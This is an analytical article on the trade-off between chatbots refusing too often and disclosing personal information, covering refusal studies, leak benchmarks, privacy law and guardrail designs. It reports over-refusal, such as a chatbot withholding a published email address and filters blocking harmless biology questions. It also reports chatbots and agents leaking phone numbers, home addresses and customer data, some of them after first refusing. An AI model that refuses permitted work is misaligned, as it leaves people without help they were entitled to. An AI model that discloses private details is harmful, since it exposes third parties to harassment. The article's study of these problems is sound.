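*Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a New York Times report syndicated in Deccan Herald, describes the case of David Mayer, a theatre professor who died in 2023. He had been mistaken for a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list who used the same name as an alias, and his family said this had led to frozen payments and disrupted travel. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block on his name.

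Unlike a trained model, a blocklist gives the same result every time the text matches an entry, so a user gains nothing by asking again or accepting an offer to keep looking. A list of phone numbers would also avoid the problem of shared names and could leave the rest of an answer intact. It could have stopped Gemini from giving Fernando's number to strangers, wherever the number came from. But the company would have to store the numbers that people want to hide, and remove them when phone companies reassign them to businesses.

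It would also protect only people who know they need it. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep their details out of ChatGPT's answers. Applicants must provide proof of identity, reasons, and links to the chats where the details appear. Someone whose number ChatGPT gave to a stranger may never see that chat. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, but does not explain how it enforces the ones it approves.

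### Facts spread over several messages

Filters that look for one detail at a time are badly suited to catching aggregation. Suppose a chatbot mentions a woman's employer in one answer, her neighbourhood in another and her weekly running club in a third. No answer contains a phone number or street address, so a filter that checks each one separately could pass all three, although together they may reveal where to find her. Giving Privacy Filter the whole conversation would not solve this, because the filter has no label for an employer or a routine.

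*CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) proposes a filter that scores a whole conversation to protect the user's own data, not data about people the user asks about. A bank customer, for example, might tell the bank's assistant their name, city, employer and income in separate messages, and the bank's system might send the full conversation to another company's model each time. The filter sits between the bank's system and that model and tracks which types of detail have appeared so far.

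Each type has a weight, such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a location and 0.3 for an organisation. The score adds up the types, counting each one more heavily when others are present:

score = Σ w × (1 + 0.3d),

where w is a type's weight and d is the number of other types linked to it. A name alone scores 0.6. Adding a city raises the score to (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3 = 1.43, and adding an employer raises it to (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3) × 1.6 = 2.24. In Panjwani's main test, CAMP acts once the score reaches 2. It replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones, sends the altered version to the model, and restores the real details in the reply.

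CAMP links every type of personal information in a conversation to every other, so the number of links per type, d, is always the number of types minus one. The links therefore reflect only how many types appear, and no pair counts as more revealing than any other. The score also ignores how many people share a fact, so naming a village of 200 people raises it as much as naming London.

Panjwani tested CAMP on four synthetic conversations of seven to ten turns each, about healthcare, hiring, finance and general matters. Presidio, checking one message at a time, let through three to six types of detail per conversation, while CAMP reportedly let through none. That zero is hard to reconcile with CAMP's design. CAMP always blocks a few details, such as card numbers, but it forwards everything else unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, which took until turn 5 in the general conversation.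 The other company would already have received the earlier details by then, so the zero presumably counts only what CAMP sent afterwards.

Adapting CAMP to protect other people would be harder, because the filter would have to work out which facts in a conversation concern the same person. It would also need a different score, because the current one doesn't distinguish public figures from private people. The statement that Marie Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris and taught at the Sorbonne contains a name, a location and an organisation, so it would score 2.24, the same as a private person's name, city and employer.

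## What does it cost to refuse too often or to disclose too much, and who pays?

Loosening a chatbot's guardrails to avoid over-refusal usually risks more wrongful disclosures, and tightening them has the opposite effect. Rob Shavell, the chief executive of DeleteMe, has said that chatbots have guardrails but are also built to answer customers' questions. DeleteMe charges people to remove their details from data brokers' sites, so it gains business when they worry about exposure. The complaints it receives come from people worried enough to look for help, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots disclose personal information.

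Researchers have also complained that chatbots refuse too often. In June 2026, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv objected that Claude had withheld a researcher's email address even though it appears in that person's papers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, replied that Microsoft's Copilot had refused to look up one such address but completed a list of them.

Copilot refused to give a single published address but agreed to provide a list, which is riskier because it is more useful to a spammer. That could have been chance. Claude's refusal was only a small inconvenience if the user had the paper open, but small inconveniences add up when a chatbot has millions of users.

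### How users react to a refusal

A company could measure how refusals affect users by answering some requests it would normally refuse and watching what users do next. But this would mean giving out harmful answers on purpose, and a business that rents a model often can't change how it refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used old chat logs instead. Because a model's replies are partly random, nearly identical requests are sometimes refused in one conversation and answered in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for what the request said and how risky a moderation system rated it.

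The study covered 15 models, some in two sets of logs, and produced 13 reasonably precise estimates. In seven of these estimates, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 in the January 2024 version.

A simple comparison would often have exaggerated how much refusals make users leave, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. With the model Koala-13B, users who got a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue, but the adjusted difference was about 3 points.

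Users who keep chatting after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, refusals appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points, although the margin of error included a decrease. Of users' responses to refusals, 41% were empty messages, which made the model generate a new reply, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that counted these users as retained would be treating attempts to get past its guardrails as success.

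These figures come from old models on two research platforms, whose users included many enthusiasts and testers. They also cover risky requests in general, and someone who is refused a clinic's phone number may react differently from someone who is refused a violent story.

Users also mark down refusals in votes and ratings. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. A model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. Pasch didn't adjust for the kinds of request that led to refusals, so some of the gap may reflect the requests themselves.

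*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinated ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Where refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, consistent with Zheng and colleagues' findings on refusal styles. Satisfaction is a particularly bad target for contact details, because a user may be pleased with an invented phone number until they call it and reach a stranger.

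### Over-refusal in recent models

Companies report over-refusal in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

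Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, released in June, refused malicious coding requests related to cyberattacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. This is evidence that a better model can reduce one error without increasing the other, although a company can still trade one error for the other by making any given model stricter or looser.

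Refusal rates on harmless requests can be very low. In late 2025, Anthropic measured a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, or about one refusal in 430 requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic chose the test questions because they sounded sensitive.

A low refusal rate for the model doesn't guarantee a low rate for the product, because a filter can interrupt requests that the model would have answered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change to a system that switched users to a less capable model after some biology questions. The old version did this too often, including for people asking about symptoms or lab results. In testing, the update cut these switches by about 85%, which suggests that a cautious filter can inconvenience many users before anyone adjusts it.

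None of these figures covers requests for personal information. The Fable 5.1 card has sections on child safety, self-harm, eating disorders and election integrity, but none on privacy. A model could do very well on all the published tests and still refuse to copy an email address from a paper.

### Customer-service bots

A customer-service bot often has access to a company's own records, so a wrongful disclosure can expose information that was never on the web. Unlike a public chatbot's operator, though, the company can ask customers to log in, and it usually knows which records each of them may see.

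Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested in *CRMArena-Pro* whether protecting such records makes a bot less useful. The researchers, who work at the business software company Salesforce, filled a test system with invented customers, orders and internal documents, then gave models tools to search it and ordinary business tasks to do. In the business-to-business version, they also sent 240 requests that the models should have refused. A third were for other customers' private details, and the rest were for internal data or confidential company knowledge.

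With standard instructions, the models refused almost none of these requests. The researchers then added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows results before and after that change for five of the nine models, first for single messages and then for longer conversations.

| Model | Tasks completed: single message | Tasks completed: conversation | Sensitive requests refused: single message | Sensitive requests refused: conversation |
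|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.8% → 33.1% | 26.5% → 22.7% | 0.4% → 24.2% | 0.8% → 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% → 9.5% | 20.2% → 16.4% | 0% → 34.2% | 0.4% → 26.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% → 8.5% | 13.7% → 11.0% | 0% → 62.9% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.9% → 7.4% | 26.1% → 15.1% | 0.4% → 24.2% | 0.4% → 23.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.6% → 22.5% | 22.0% → 28.1% | 0% → 1.7% | 0.4% → 1.7% |

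The results are more mixed than the clear trade-off Huang and colleagues describe. Averaged across the nine models, task completion fell by 0.8 percentage points with single messages and 2.5 points in conversations. GPT-4o mini had the largest increase in refusals and no drop in task completion on single messages, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's task completion fell 11 points in conversations. Each score is based on only 200 task questions, so changes of a point or two mean little.

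The new instruction also gave weak protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed to refuse about three quarters of the sensitive requests. Some of those replies may not have disclosed anything, though. The judge looked for a refusal or some sign that the model recognized the information as confidential, so a model that searched for a customer's phone number and found nothing could have failed the test.

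These models are now old, but much stronger ones still make similar mistakes. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, including handling refunds and tracking customers' orders. Nobody tried to trick the agents, yet none handled every task both correctly and safely. Agents that finished a task often looked up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people.

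Baek and colleagues also point out that an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. For example, an agent that fails to send an email can't disclose a customer's medical details in it. They therefore excluded safety checks that an agent didn't get far enough to reach, and recorded how often this happened.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) made a similar correction when it tested 15 agents that operate software much as a person would, measuring leaks only in runs where the agent attempted the task. Among agents that completed more than 75% of their tasks, the leak rate ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least on these tasks, an agent can evidently be useful without leaking information in most runs, although none of these agents avoided leaks entirely.

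Stricter controls can still keep tasks from being completed. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined teams of AI agents and found that task success fell to between 35% and 65% when the agents could share no sensitive data with one another. That rule is extreme, like forbidding a bank's call centre to tell its fraud team which account is at risk. With the more selective method in *PrivacyFlow* (2026), GPT-5.4 protected privacy better but fully completed fewer sequences of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 21% on the strictest measure of completion with or without the method.

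A company can also miss disclosures if it checks only what the bot tells the customer. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that agents most often disclosed more than necessary in support tickets, the notes staff use to pass a problem along. Agents tended to write up everything they had seen. A customer asking about a late parcel might never know that the ticket also mentioned a payment dispute, or how many employees could read it.

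### The costs of disclosure

Mistakes by public chatbots often affect people who aren't in the conversation. The Israeli developer whose number Gemini gave out for PayBox had to deal with that company's customers. Fernando got calls about mangoes and medical treatments. Each call is a small nuisance, but the person who gets the calls can't correct the chatbot's answer and may not find out where the number came from.

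Disclosing a correct home address can do far more damage than refusing to give it. A harasser can use the address to send threats, make false reports to the police or turn up at the door. Disclosure is also much harder to undo. Someone who is refused an address can ask elsewhere, but someone whose stalker has learned their address may have to move. Even changing a leaked phone number means telling everyone who had the old one.

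Disclosing personal information can be fatal, as a case from before chatbots shows. In 1999, a man paid an online information broker called Docusearch for details about Amy Boyer, including where she worked. He went there and killed her. In 2003, the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* that investigators who sell personal information owe a duty of reasonable care to the people it concerns, not only to their paying customers, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks. The ruling is binding only in New Hampshire, and a chatbot provider would argue that answering questions is different from selling an investigation.

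No one knows how often a chatbot's answer leads to stalking, so any estimate of the average harm is partly a guess. A victim rarely learns how the stalker found them, and a company can't tell from its logs what a user did after the conversation ended. Grok gave Futurism the current home addresses of ten private people, but a journalist was asking, so the test measured exposure and not injury.

### Public information under European and Californian law

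Whether a company can be penalised for repeating public information depends on where it operates. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, with no general exemption for public information. A company that collects a phone number from a web page needs a legal basis for doing so, such as a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. People can ask the company to correct or erase their data, and can object to its use.

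One GDPR provision does depend on whether information is public, which may explain some of the confusion. The regulation generally bans processing especially sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, but the ban doesn't apply to data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, such as a politician's party membership. The regulation's ordinary rules still apply to such data.

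A Google search for the name of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the sale of his property to recover debts. He brought a case, and in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, even if the newspaper may lawfully keep the page online. The decision did not deal with chatbots, but it would be odd if a chatbot that summarised the same page had fewer duties than a search engine that linked to it.

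California's Consumer Privacy Act takes nearly the opposite approach, because its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information. That term covers government records, information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media, and information that someone shared without limiting it to a specific audience. It does not cover everything a search engine can find.

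| Information | GDPR | California Consumer Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number that someone posted on her own open web page | Covered | Generally excluded |
| A home address in a government property record | Covered | Generally excluded |
| A phone number leaked from a hacked customer database | Covered | Covered |
| A profile inferred from public records | Covered | Inferences can be covered |

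The last row matters most for aggregation. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference about a person can be personal information even if a business drew it from public records. In February 2025, the state's privacy agency settled a case against Background Alert, a company that built profiles by combining public records and inferring who might be connected to whom. The company had failed to register as a data broker and agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay a $50,000 fine.

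California has also amended its Act to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. A company therefore can't avoid the law by arguing that a memorised phone number is only a pattern of numbers in a model. But the Act still excludes the number if it counts as publicly available.

Other American laws protect particular groups. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a gunman killed a federal judge's son at her home in 2020. The law lets judges, police officers and some others tell a business to stop disclosing their home address, and a business that doesn't comply can owe at least $1,000 for each violation. It is meant to deal with the problem that these addresses may be in public records.

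Regulators have so far given companies only indirect guidance about chatbots that reveal contact details. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority because ChatGPT had falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children. The answer included correct details about his family and home town. The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Someone whose phone number a chatbot gives out as a pharmacy's could make the same argument.

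A month later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok. The inquiry covers training, not what a chatbot tells users. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum, so a company can't treat it as the expected cost of a disclosure.

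### People at risk also need answers

Some of the people harmed by disclosure also need chatbots. Someone hiding from a former partner may ask how the partner found their new address, or whether a search for their name still reveals it. Refusing to discuss these subjects doesn't protect anyone in that conversation.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots answer people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. They collected questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts rated 268 of the answers to questions from people seeking protection.

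The experts found that 81% of answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 86% had at least one fault when safety problems were included. None of the models refused a question, so over-refusal wasn't the cause. In 21 answers, the models recommended virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, for problems they don't solve, such as spyware already on a phone. In 80 answers, the models failed to warn that a sudden change, such as cutting off a partner's access, might make the abuse worse. In 27, they failed to suggest that survivors ask search engines to remove old results or set up alerts for their own names.

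The researchers also asked 114 survivors to rate how confident they would feel following the advice in the answers. Aimee received the highest average rating, although the experts had judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the worst result of the four. Survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and the rest. Only 22 answers counted as perfect, so the test could easily have missed a difference, but the result gives companies little reason to rely on user ratings here.

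All four models also answered some questions that could help an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two thirds of them. This is worrying because the models gave survivors poor advice and didn't reliably refuse to help abusers. Stricter refusal training could reduce the help abusers get, but it wouldn't improve the advice to survivors, and it might stop some of them from getting any.

Part of the difficulty is that the same facts can help both well-meaning users and abusers. For example, parents and abusers can use the same monitoring app. Prakash and colleagues found that models often assumed such apps were legitimate because official app stores sell them.

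The models in this study are old, and the researchers tested only single questions without extended reasoning. Newer models may give much better advice. The study still shows why a company shouldn't treat every answer about stalking as a risk and every refusal as harmless.

### When refusing is worth it

The two kinds of cost can be combined in a simple rule. Suppose that answering a request produces a benefit B if the user is legitimate and a harm H if the user means to hurt someone. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of answering is

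(1 − p)B − pH.

If a refusal has a value of zero, the chatbot should refuse when this expression is negative. That happens when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or

p > B / (B + H).

Suppose that a harmful answer does 200 times as much damage as a legitimate answer does good. This figure, like the others in this calculation, is invented. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the chatbot should refuse if more than about one such request in 200 would lead to harm, even when most of the people asking are legitimate.

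A company that considers only its own losses may choose a higher threshold. If it bears 5% of the harm, through lawsuits, fines or bad publicity, H falls from 200B to 10B in its calculation, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. For any request with a probability of harm between 0.5% and 9%, the company would gain by answering, but everyone taken together would lose.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, each with a 3% chance of harm. Answering them all would be expected to produce 970B of benefit and 30 × 200B = 6,000B of harm. The company would count only 300B of that harm and see a net gain of 670B. The overall loss would be 5,030B, borne almost entirely by the 30 people harmed.

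The people whose information a chatbot discloses are usually not the company's customers. The professor in the University of Washington students' test didn't have to use ChatGPT for it to reveal her address, and she couldn't have protected herself by switching to Claude. Economists call this an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. Customers who dislike refusals can complain or leave, but a person whose address a chatbot discloses may not know it happened.

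The 9% figure depends on the company's share of the benefit as well as its share of the harm:

| Invented assumptions, with H = 200B | Refuse above |
|---|---|
| All the benefit and all the harm count | 0.5% |
| The company counts all the benefit and 5% of the harm | 9.1% |
| As above, and refusing a legitimate user costs the company a further B | 16.7% |
| The company counts all the benefit and 50% of the harm | 1.0% |
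| The company counts 5% of the benefit and 5% of the harm | 0.5% |

The last row contains the best objection to the argument. A chatbot company doesn't receive the full value of its answers, because a user who finds a lost relative pays no more than one who asks for a recipe. If the company's share of the benefit equaled its share of the harm, the right threshold for the company would also be right for everybody. But a refusal can directly cost the company money if the user leaves, as Kireyev's results suggest some do, and that raises its threshold again.

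The row with 50% of the harm may better describe a bank or a shop. If its customer-service bot reveals someone's order history, the person harmed is probably another customer, who can close their account or sue the company for failing to protect its records. Such a business therefore has a stronger reason to be careful than the provider of a general chatbot, but the customer-service tests suggest that these businesses' bots aren't always careful.

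The threshold also depends on what users would do after a refusal. If half of the legitimate users would find the information elsewhere, an answer is worth only 0.5B to them on average. If 90% of the harmful users would find it anyway, answering adds 20B of harm instead of 200B. The threshold then rises to 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%, which quantifies the argument that refusals mainly inconvenience honest people.

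The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows H or p very precisely. The threshold would be about 5% if H were 20B and about 0.05% if H were 2,000B. A company would also have to distinguish a request with a 0.3% chance of harm from one with a 1% chance, often from a name and a sentence of explanation.

Companies nonetheless make adjustments of this kind. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless uses. In terms of the rule, a higher H lowered the threshold. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This responds to a higher p for those users.

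A flag on the account would help protect personal information only if the user had done something suspicious before. Someone angry at a former partner may have years of ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, which would make their first request for an address look safe.

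## Which designs protect people without refusing more legitimate requests?

A request for a former partner's address looks more worrying after the user has spent ten messages raging about her, even if the account has a clean history. A filter that checks only the latest message can't use that context, so judging the whole conversation is one way to improve a guardrail.

### Judging the whole conversation

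*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a scorer that runs alongside ordinary filters and updates after every turn. It tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the model has become less likely to refuse. If the score passes a threshold, the product can show a warning, log the conversation or apply stricter rules. The design is partly meant to prevent sensitive information from being pieced together over several messages.

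A version of the scorer was trained on artificial conversations and tested on 972 others, including 750 attacks written by people. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation about 92% of the time. But these attacks weren't specifically about privacy, and the scorer struggled with aggregation. Its measure of accumulated information could rate harmless conversations about Marie Curie or Alan Turing as riskier than the profiling of an invented private person, because the harmless conversations mention many names and places. CAMP's formula has the same weakness.

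The main drawback is false alarms. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports that one whole-conversation detector wrongly flagged 120 of 587 harmless conversations (20.4%) that were designed to look suspicious. In another test, a threshold that cut false alarms to 4.9% of harmless conversations caught only 18.1% of unsafe ones. If 1% of conversations were unsafe, fewer than 4% of the flags at that threshold would be correct. Flags this unreliable could justify a closer check but not a refusal.

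A language model could make that closer check. *TRACE* (2026) instructs a judge model to write out the strongest harmless and harmful readings of a conversation before scoring it. The judge then considers whether the follow-ups are natural or "selectively narrow toward operationally risky details". This should reduce snap judgements, but people with legitimate reasons, such as process servers, also ask questions that narrow towards an address.

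OpenAI already uses context from earlier messages in ChatGPT, though for different risks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many unsafe responses remained.

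ChatGPT can also carry warning signs from one conversation to another in "safety summaries", short notes that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with these summaries and those written without them. A similar system might connect an angry conversation on Monday with a request for an address on Friday, but it would also create a sensitive record about people who were only venting.

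### Checking each search

A chatbot can also find personal information while handling a harmless request. Suppose a user asks for a physiotherapist's opening hours, and the search returns an old CV with the physiotherapist's home address. Nothing in the conversation is suspicious, so the guardrail has to act on the search itself.

A company can apply its privacy rule to the query before the search runs, to the results before the model reads them, and to the final answer. Checking the query can prevent a search for a home address. Filtering the results can remove a physiotherapist's address while keeping her opening hours.

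Each check also needs the user's original request, because a single step may otherwise look like routine data processing, as it did in *Profiling for Pennies*. A product could send that request with every query, so that the check treats a search for a staff page as part of an attempt to find someone's home.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* offers the closest evidence in its tests of PrivacyChecker. PrivacyChecker lists each flow of information in a task using Nissenbaum's five parameters, then decides whether to allow that flow. A company can put it in the model's general instructions, build it into particular tools, or run it as a gate before each action. Microsoft tested it by giving OpenAI's o3 tasks such as answering an email when the model's files also contained private details. The table shows how often o3 leaked those details, first with a general instruction to respect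 privacy and then with PrivacyChecker.

| Test | General instruction | PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, fixed scenarios | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, fixed scenarios | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

PrivacyChecker helped in every test, but with three tools the model still leaked information about one time in six. Microsoft writes that the method preserved other models' ability to complete tasks in an earlier test, but gives no task-success figures for o3. The results also concern information the agent already had, not strangers' details it found by searching.

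*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a stricter design, AirGapAgent, in which one model selects the data a task needs and only that data reaches the model that deals with outsiders. In the same way, a search chatbot could pass on only the physiotherapist's opening hours.

This would make some answers worse, because the second model would have less context. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, found that giving GPT-5 longer entries helped it convey more of the necessary information but also made it leak more. Extra checks also make answers slower and more expensive, especially in a deep research report with dozens of searches.

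### Better offers and partial answers

A chatbot that won't give a professor's home address can still offer her department's phone number, but it shouldn't offer to keep looking for her home. A company could train a model to tell these offers apart by scoring each one by what would happen if the user accepted.

In the earlier invented example of safe-completion training, an offer to keep searching earned a reward of 0.8 because the reply contained no address. If the grader also checked the next turn and found the address there, the offer's safety score would be zero, and so would its reward. The suggestion to contact the department would keep its 0.6. Checking the next turn would take extra computation during training but wouldn't remove useful offers. This approach is still untested in practice.

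A chatbot that gives partial answers also needs to keep following the privacy rule on the next turn. When Sherman asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a home address, both refused and suggested alternatives such as an office contact. ChatGPT also offered to draft a message asking the person for their details. But after one follow-up, both told him about people-search services. Gemini named several, while ChatGPT described them only in general terms until he asked for names.

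Sherman considers ChatGPT's response slightly better because it required another step. Still, after refusing to provide an address, ChatGPT gave the user most of what they needed to find it. Under OpenAI's privacy rule, ChatGPT arguably should have limited the second answer too, although general information about data brokers also helps people remove their own details.

Forwarding a message would help some users more than giving them an office number. A university department can forward a letter to a retired professor without revealing where she lives. A provider could similarly forward a user's message to an address the user never sees. This would help journalists seeking comment and people looking for lost relatives, but not someone who has to deliver court papers in person. It could also let a harasser reach someone who has blocked them, so the provider would need to let people refuse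 all messages.

### Training models on contextual integrity

Several research groups have tried to teach models which information suits a situation. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, gave models tasks such as booking a medical treatment, along with a mixture of facts about the user. Some facts were necessary for the task and others were inappropriate to share, but nothing marked which was which. The model had to reason about each fact before writing its message, and then received the reward

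R = (share of necessary facts included) − (share of restricted facts included).

Suppose a task has four necessary facts and two restricted ones. A message with three of the necessary facts and one restricted fact earns 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. A message with all four necessary facts and neither restricted one earns 1. A message with all six facts or none of them earns 0, so a model can't get a good reward by refusing every task.

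The researchers trained the models on 590 synthetic examples. The table shows results on separate test examples, before and after training. A message counted as a disclosure if it contained any restricted fact, and as a success if it contained every necessary fact.

| Model | Disclosure | Task success | Success without disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.8% → 42.2% | 53.1% → 51.6% | 12.5% → 28.1% |
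| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.1% → 25.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4% → 21.9% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 20.3% | 64.3% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% → 10.9% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |

Disclosure fell sharply in all five models, while task success rose in three and fell slightly in two. The gains for Llama and Mistral may be less reliable than they look, because their "before" percentages correspond to fractions of 42 and 49 examples, while most of the others correspond to fractions of 64. The researchers may have left out answers in the wrong format, in which case the before and after figures cover different examples.

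The training also reduced leakage without lowering helpfulness on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human annotations. According to Microsoft, leakage fell from 50.3% to 33.7% for the 7B Qwen model, while helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.08 out of 3. Instructing Mistral to reason about contextual integrity cut leakage from 47.9% to 28.8% but lowered helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17. With training instead, Mistral leaked slightly more, at 31.1%, but its helpfulness rose to 1.84.

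Llama's leakage rate hardly changed on PrivacyLens, from 18.2% to 18.5%. But the rate was low partly because the model often failed to help. Among its helpful answers, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

Lan and colleagues' reward depends on matching keywords, so a model could reveal a restricted fact in different words without losing any reward. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead used 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who marked where an agent's message leaked sensitive information or left out something useful. During training, a judge model scored new messages using people's comments on two sample messages for the same task. They also penalised very short messages, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

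The table shows results on 200 test scenarios. An "omission" means the message left out information the task needed, and a "clean" message has neither a leak nor an omission.

| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with a privacy instruction | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a privacy instruction | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
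| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron after keyword training | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron after training with human judgements | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The privacy instruction reduced GPT-5.5's leaks without increasing omissions, but with it, Claude left out more useful information. Keyword training reduced Nemotron's leaks partly by making it withhold more. Training with human judgements reduced both leaks and omissions in Nemotron. In Qwen3-8B, another small model, it cut leaks from 74.6% to 41.2% but raised omissions from 41.2% to 48.8%.

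Tamber and colleagues chose scenarios in which models had already leaked information, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Language models graded the results, using the human annotations as a guide. People agreed only 78% of the time on whether a message leaked information.

The larger limitation is that the agent in these experiments already has someone's private data and learns what to tell other people, whereas a search chatbot has to decide what to tell its user about a stranger. The same reasoning should apply, but a provider would have to train and test the chatbot on that task.

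### Asking who the user is and why

A chatbot that can't judge a request from context could ask the user to explain it. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested how models respond to such explanations. They simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user with a harmless purpose began with a question that sounded harmful. In some, the user explained that purpose or asked for something that fitted it. In others, the user only objected, rephrased the question or made small talk.

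The table shows how much each model provided of the information the user really needed, and how harmful its worst reply was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Information: first reply | Information: no explanation | Information: with explanation | Harm: first reply | Harm: no explanation | Harm: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
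| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Explanations made the models much more useful. Zheng and colleagues describe the loss of safety as minimal, but in all 14 models they tested, harmfulness rose more with explanations than without them. Claude Haiku's increase was small, which suggests that a model can respond to an explanation while staying cautious. Qwen3-Next's harmfulness score came close to 4, the level the researchers count as harmful.

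Every user in this study was harmless by design, but a stalker could type the same explanation. Suppose that 3% of the people asking for an address mean harm, and that 90% of legitimate users and 60% of harmful ones give a convincing reason. Among the people who pass this check, the share who mean harm is

(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.9) ≈ 2.0%.

That is lower than 3%, but still four times the 0.5% threshold in the earlier invented example. To get below it, the check would have to let harmful users through at most about a sixth as often as legitimate ones, which a typed sentence is unlikely to do.

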